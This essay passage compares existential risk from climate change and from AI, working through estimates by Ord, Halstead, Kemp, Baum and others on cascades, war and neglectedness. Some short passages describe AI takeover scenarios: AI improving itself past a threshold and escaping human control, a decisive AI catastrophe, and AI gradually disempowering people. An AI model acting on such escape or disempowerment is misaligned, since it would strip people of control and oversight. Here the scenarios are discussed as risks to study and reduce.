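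Even there, his judgement depends on which economists are right. The studies he trusts add up damage sector by sector, and find that 4°C of warming would leave India's income per person in 2100 about 8 to 15% lower than it would have been. Burke and colleagues estimate a loss of 80%, based on how economies respond to hot years. With that loss, India would still be more than three times as rich as today, but it would have far less to spend on keeping the peace than it would have had without the warming.

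Halstead built a rough model from these judgements and acknowledged that almost no literature supports many of its inputs. He assumed that all the risk comes from conflict between India and Pakistan or between India and China, and that most of it takes effect through AI, engineered diseases and unforeseen technologies. His best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe through great-power war. His pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000.

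In the pessimistic version, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them, so climate change is responsible for about 7% of the risk of that war (1/3 × 1/5). He also supposes that this rivalry accounts for 10% of the AI risk that great-power war creates, 30% of the biological risk and 20% of the risk from other technologies.

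Ord thinks great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points to existential risk this century. If a fifth of that came from India and Pakistan, and climate change were responsible for 7% of their share, it would add about 0.02 points, or 1 in 4,400. These are only some of Halstead's assumptions, so his pessimistic total is higher.

Leaving out the United States and China matters more than any of these percentages. If their rivalry accounts for half of Ord's 1.7 percentage points, and climate change is responsible for just 1% of that half, this alone would add 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. That is more than eight times Halstead's best guess for the total risk. Historians could not detect an effect as small as 1% in the record of past wars. Halstead has good reasons to think the effect is weak, but his estimate is right only if the effect is very close to zero.

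Halstead's model also covers only war, although he presents the result as the total indirect risk from climate change. Ord's higher figure of 0.1 to 1% is based on political strain, which can weaken the world's defences without any war, so Halstead's low figure does not refute it.

### Links in combination

When the critic on the forum asked how likely a global food catastrophe was, the author who replied gave no number but later offered a paper by Catherine Richards. In it, Richards, Lupton and Allwood present a causal loop diagram of climate change, food insecurity and the collapse of societies. Beard and Hobson (2024), who reprint the paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, say it is based on an extensive literature review. Kemp and colleagues count 41 studies in its evidence base and say that these cover deaths, conflict and emigration as contributors to collapse.

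A causal loop diagram consists of factors joined by arrows. An arrow is positive if the two factors rise and fall together, and negative if one falls when the other rises. The arrows can form loops that reinforce a change or dampen it. *Understanding the links between human health, ecosystem health, and food systems*, a study of small island states, explains that such diagrams are qualitative and contain no effect sizes. Richards and colleagues therefore provide evidence that the links in something like a death spiral exist, which Beard and colleagues had mostly argued from examples. But Richards and colleagues cannot show whether each round of damage is larger or smaller than the one before, because the arrows are the same in a spiral that grows and one that dies out.

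In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected this sort of question. They say IPCC reports cover warming of 3°C or more less than its likelihood warrants, and a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9% discussed extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. They suggest this is because the Paris Agreement drew attention to 1.5 and 2°C, climate scientists prefer to err on the side of caution, and complex risks are harder to study. *Assessing cascading effects of climate change on the UK food system* also reports that researchers have paid much less attention to cascades than to direct effects, and that real interest in cascades affecting food security began only in 2018.

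Several groups wrote to the journal in response. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophes deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. The highest emissions scenarios, which they regard as implausible, made up about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Kemp and colleagues had used a scenario with heavy coal use and no climate policy to project that 2 billion people would live in extreme heat by about 2070, compared with 30 million now. For a more realistic high scenario, Burgess and colleagues give warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 and economic damage of roughly 2 to 15%, in a world where most people are much richer. They also warned that predictions of doom can do harm, citing fears of overpopulation that contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child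 policy.

The objection to the coal-heavy scenario is fair, but it mostly affects when the warming would occur. Warming reaches 2.8°C by about 2070 in that scenario, and about the same level by 2100 under current policies. The number of people exposed would also differ, because the projection is based on rapid population growth.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that their critics had confused catastrophe with high warming. The outcome depends on five layers: emissions, how the Earth system responds, how severe the impacts are, how fragile societies are and how people react. Disaster could occur in any of them. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers were independent, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

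This calculation is weaker than it looks, because the 99% is only an assumption and a failure in any one layer is treated as enough for a catastrophe. High emissions harm nobody unless the climate responds, and a severe drought need not become a catastrophe in a resilient society. If all five layers had to fail, the same assumptions would give 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The real structure must lie between these extremes, and the layers are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. Their general point is still sound, because we cannot judge how likely a catastrophe is from a temperature forecast alone.

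When Halstead's report came out, some readers similarly objected that, despite its length, it barely mentioned cascades and did not respond directly to Beard and colleagues or to Richards and colleagues. He answered that he had read those papers and dealt with their claims in the relevant chapters, especially the one on agriculture. He argued that every risk is either direct or indirect, so if he had assessed each pathway correctly, he had assessed the total. One critic replied that sorting risks by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters would be just as complete. Halstead accepted the comparison and said that anyone who correctly assessed the viruses with odd-lettered names and those with even-lettered names would indeed have assessed the danger from viruses.

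He is right about the logic, provided that the estimate for each pathway accounts for the effects of the others. His estimates only partly do this. He expects economic damage to be too small to cause many wars, but bases this on economic models that he acknowledges leave out conflict. If conflict did a lot of economic damage, his estimates of both economic damage and war would be too low. His critics mostly argued about method and did not show that including cascades would change his conclusions much. Testing this would require a model in which a bad harvest raises the chance of war and war reduces the next harvest.

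## Ranking climate change against AI

Even without such a model, people who want to protect humanity's future have to choose what to work on, and many compare climate change with artificial intelligence (AI). When they say climate change matters less, they may mean that the existential risk it poses is small in absolute terms, that this risk is smaller than the risk from AI, or that an extra hour or pound does more good spent on AI.

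Whether climate change is a serious risk, whether it is a greater risk than AI, and whether it is the better one to work on are separate questions. A 1% risk of losing humanity's whole future would be enormous, even though it would be only a tenth of a 10% risk. A smaller risk can also be the better one to work on if almost nobody is working on it. Beard and colleagues argue against dismissing the climate risk as small, but they mention AI only in passing and don't rank the two.

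### What Ord's estimates imply

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the existential risk from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century. Like his figure for climate change, this is a personal judgement. Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* cites a 2017 survey of hundreds of leading AI researchers, whose median answers implied about a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Both estimates predate most of the AI systems now in use.

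Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for the direct risk from climate change. The gap narrows once indirect effects count, because climate change could make AI itself more dangerous. As Ord suggested to 80,000 Hours, political strain from climate change might raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. If the AI risk is 10% with that strain, then without it the risk would be

10% ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9.1%.

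Climate change would therefore contribute about 0.9 percentage points through AI. To match AI, it would have to contribute about 9 more points in ways that do not involve AI.

On Ord's figures, climate change cannot be as great an existential risk as AI. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, or about 16.7%, and AI makes up 10 points of that. Even if climate change accounted for all of the remaining 6.7 points, it would be a smaller risk than AI. So someone who thinks climate change is as great a risk as AI must believe that AI is much safer than Ord thinks, or that total existential risk is much higher.

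The first option is worth testing because estimates for AI vary widely. The table keeps Ord's other rough guesses fixed, at 0.1 points for the direct climate risk and 0.3 points for the effect of climate strain on engineered pandemics.

| AI risk | Climate contribution through AI | Total climate contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 points | 1.3 points |
| 4% | 0.36 points | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 0.09 points | 0.5 points |
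| 0.44% | 0.04 points | 0.44 points |

On these guesses, the AI risk would have to be less than a twentieth of Ord's figure for climate change to be the greater risk. The result depends more on how strongly climate change affects the other risks, which nobody has measured. Climate change would have to double the AI risk to account for half of it, for example by making governments so hostile to each other that they could not agree on any limits for AI.

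This simple sum also leaves out overlap. The 0.9 points belong to both problems, since removing either climate change or AI would remove them. And it overstates the benefit of preventing one catastrophe if another would have followed it.

Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects to using such figures at all. He calls Ord's climate estimate largely baseless, because even the best forecasters of geopolitical events have little accuracy beyond a year. If that is right, the objection applies at least as strongly to the estimates for AI, because researchers there have no equivalent of the climate record to check their judgement against. It is therefore a reason to distrust any ranking, not a reason to rank climate change above AI.

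### Indirect effects and neglectedness

Halstead argues that counting indirect effects would not move climate change up the ranking, because the other risks have them too. His main example is biotechnology. If it allowed many more people to make weapons of mass destruction, he thinks the effects on the world economy and on relations between states would be enormous, well before anyone caused human extinction. In general, he says, we should expect greater direct risks to have greater indirect effects.

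The rule is doubtful, since Ord treats a war between great powers as one of the largest risk factors even though he thinks it might well not end humanity. But Halstead needs only the weaker point that it is unfair to compare the direct and indirect effects of climate change with the direct effects of AI alone. A full comparison would have to include AI's indirect effects, such as disrupting economies and helping people build weapons, which could happen without AI ever escaping human control.

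His other argument is about neglectedness, or how little effort a problem already receives. In 2022 he estimated that philanthropists spent about $10 billion a year on climate change and society as a whole spent $1 trillion. He asked readers to imagine that philanthropists gave it only a few million dollars and only a few hundred people thought it important, and said that other global catastrophic risks were in an even worse position. He would like those risks to receive comparable attention without reducing spending on climate change.

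Halstead's figures are now four years old, and his picture was not meant to be an account of spending on AI safety. But the argument can hold even if spending has changed a lot. Suppose every doubling of spending on a problem removes the same share of its risk. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent. If philanthropists now gave $1 billion a year to reducing AI risk, hundreds of times more than in his picture, and still gave $10 billion to climate change, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good on AI even if the two risks were equal. If the AI risk were also ten times larger, an extra dollar would do a hundred times as much good there.

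The argument's weak point is its assumption that money is equally effective on both problems. Beard and Kemp say that the technologies needed to stop climate change already exist, whereas nobody knows how much extra research would reduce the risk from AI, and some of it might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Ord was torn about climate change. He said that if progress is easy, the millions of people who already care should manage it, and if governments refuse to act despite mass protests, one more protester is unlikely to change that.

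Beard and Kemp argue that climate change is a crowded field in which catastrophic risk is neglected, since few researchers study climate catastrophe even though the public hears a great deal about it. Ord partly agrees. He would like extra effort to go mainly to larger or more neglected risks, but he has called for substantially more research on extreme warming and on whether people could survive it. He also thinks that some opportunities are a hundred times better than others. If so, a very good project on climate catastrophe could be more valuable than an ordinary one on AI, even if AI is the better area on average.

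Halstead adds that his ranking would hold even for someone who cared only about people alive today, but this is less clear. In a world of 8 billion people, a 4% chance of extinction means 320 million expected deaths. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. At that rate, pollution would kill 320 million people in about 31 years. Air pollution is a separate problem from climate change, and cleaner energy should reduce these deaths anyway, but giving up fossil fuels would address both problems. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the case for prioritizing AI depends much more on how neglected the risk is than on its size.

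### Whether separate hazards are the right units

Beard and Kemp would rather ask how much climate change adds to a particular society's overall level of risk, and whether that risk is of extinction or of the collapse of industrial civilisation. They think "is climate change an existential risk?" is the wrong question. Ord's figures cover only existential catastrophe, which limits the comparison with AI. Climate change could rank higher as a cause of collapses from which humanity later recovered, and the sums above would not reflect this.

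Kemp goes further and writes that "no single hazard is an existential risk." He illustrates this with a story set in 2075, when the world is 4°C warmer, partly because AI has used more energy than expected. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This inflames tensions between countries already full of AI-made disinformation, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, so once the nuclear winter ends, temperatures rise by 4.5°C within decades. A modified smallpox virus, released when a laboratory was evacuated, helps kill off the survivors.

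If removing any one of the warming, the war or the virus would have saved humanity in this story, then each was necessary for the extinction. Judging each hazard by what would have happened without it therefore assigns 100% of the blame to each, for a total of 300%. A government learns little about what to do by asking which hazard was the biggest. Kemp points out that a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same conditions, so reducing a vulnerability to several hazards could achieve more than tackling any one of them.

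It is easy to overestimate how likely a story like this one is. Wiblin suggested to Ord that people find a scenario more believable as it becomes more detailed, although each added detail makes it less likely. If a story has six steps, each with a 1 in 3 chance, all six would happen only about once in 700 times. However, Kemp presents his story as speculative, and many other sequences could end the same way. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility can itself be a source of existential risk. If so, the combined probability of all such sequences matters more than the probability of any one of them.

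The objection works well against adding up a list of separate risks. It works less well against Ord's idea of a risk factor, because asking how far total risk would fall without climate change is very close to the question Beard and Kemp prefer. One can ask the same question about AI and compare the answers, as long as one does not add them.

### Halstead's reply

Gideon Futerman, who studies how reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would affect existential risk, made a similar case in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (posted under his forum name, Deogin, 2022). The talk was for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He drew on Beard and colleagues to argue that researchers should pay more attention to vulnerabilities and cascades, alongside the usual study of separate hazards.

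Halstead objected in the comments that if climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage points of existential risk through cascades, then so should many other problems that do similar economic damage. He listed eleven, including badly priced water, antibiotic resistance, restrictions on immigration, housing regulation and the war on drugs. He said that by this reasoning, these problems together would make doom "almost certain", and humanity would probably never have reached its present level of technology.

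Halstead is right to ask what makes climate change special, but his numbers do not imply near-certain doom. If each of his eleven problems independently added a 1% risk, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%. At 0.01% each, it would be about 0.1%. Reaching 90% would take roughly 230 independent problems at 1% each, and there are fewer than that, since many problems do harm through the same weak governments and strained economies. A 10.5% risk from ordinary policy failures is still hard to believe, so his reply counts against the top of the range but has little force against the bottom.

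He also asked why weather disasters had not set off global cascades in the 1920s or in 1980, when people were poorer and less able to adapt. Futerman answered, much as Beard and colleagues would, that the world economy is more tightly connected now. He added that if a cascade had a 5% chance of happening in a century, we should not expect to have seen one yet. The chance would be only about 2.5% over fifty years of a highly connected economy, so the absence of a cascade in that time is almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

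Futerman accused Halstead of a double standard for trusting speculative forecasts about AI and biotechnology while demanding much firmer evidence about climate change. Halstead answered that half an hour of reading about gene synthesis was enough to see how it could cause a global catastrophe, while after six years of research he still struggled to see how climate change could. This defence is reasonable for biotechnology, where the mechanism is fairly simple, but less convincing for AI. As Futerman observed, many people worry about AI because it might improve itself past some threshold, after which nobody can predict exactly what it would do. They accept an unspecified mechanism for AI, and Ord accepts one for climate change too, though at much lower odds.

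Their estimates are closer than one might expect from the argument. Futerman guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to existential risk, which includes Ord's estimate and extends down towards Halstead's. Even the top of that range is only a fifth of Ord's figure for AI.

Ord joined the same discussion and welcomed both approaches. He prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only when it corrects an obvious fault, and he was waiting for complex models to produce important results. Belfield, Beard's co-author, offered the example of New Zealand, which grows plenty of food but moves it by road and has closed its only oil refinery. Someone studying one hazard at a time might not notice this weakness, although it could matter in several catastrophes. The example supports looking for shared vulnerabilities, but it does not help rank climate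 change against AI.

### The same reasoning applied to AI

Halstead also asked why AI and cheap biological weapons would not count as cascading risks themselves. Researchers have since developed this idea for AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, in which a very powerful system suddenly overwhelms humanity, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived brings it down.

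Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence, even if no AI system ever rebels. Losing influence in one area then makes losing it in another more likely. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and so less reason to protect their place in the economy.

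This loop has the same structure as the death spiral that Beard and colleagues describe, and nobody has measured the strength of either. Anyone who raises their estimate of the risk from climate change because such a loop is plausible should consider doing the same for AI. Systemic reasoning therefore tends to raise both estimates and is not by itself a reason to rank climate change first.

The estimate for the climate loop is better supported than the one for the AI loop, though. Researchers have decades of data on harvests, prices and civil wars, and the links they find are often modest, but they have very little data on what happens to a state that no longer needs its people. New evidence could therefore move the AI estimate much further than the climate estimate, in either direction.

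### Deciding under uncertainty

Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that uncertainty of this kind is a reason to take a risk more seriously. Suppose the threshold for a global catastrophe is 4 on a severity scale and our best guess for climate change is 1. If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of passing the threshold is about 0.1%. If our best guess is the same but we are less sure of it, and the standard deviation is 2, the chance is nearly 7%. Baum concludes that we should treat climate change as a global catastrophic risk until research rules it out.

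The argument is sound when the best guess lies below the threshold and the extra uncertainty includes worse outcomes as well as better ones. But it also applies to AI, probably more strongly. Baum does not try to rank the two, and says that two risks can equally deserve the label while differing greatly in size. He also says that people might adapt even to extreme warming, and gives runaway AI as an example of a disaster that could leave nobody any chance to adapt. That difference favours putting AI first.

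Many decisions don't require a ranking. Like Beard and colleagues, Baum thinks large cuts in emissions are worth making whether or not climate change could cause a global catastrophe. A ranking is more useful when reducing one risk would increase another. Baum asks whether society should pursue dangerous technologies, including artificial general intelligence, that could help prevent a climate catastrophe. The case for pursuing them grows stronger as that catastrophe becomes more likely.

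The case for rushing to build advanced AI to reduce climate risk is weak on Ord's figures. Apart from its effect on AI, climate change contributes about 0.4 percentage points of existential risk. If rushing removed all of this but raised AI risk from 10% to 10.4%, the increase would cancel the gain.
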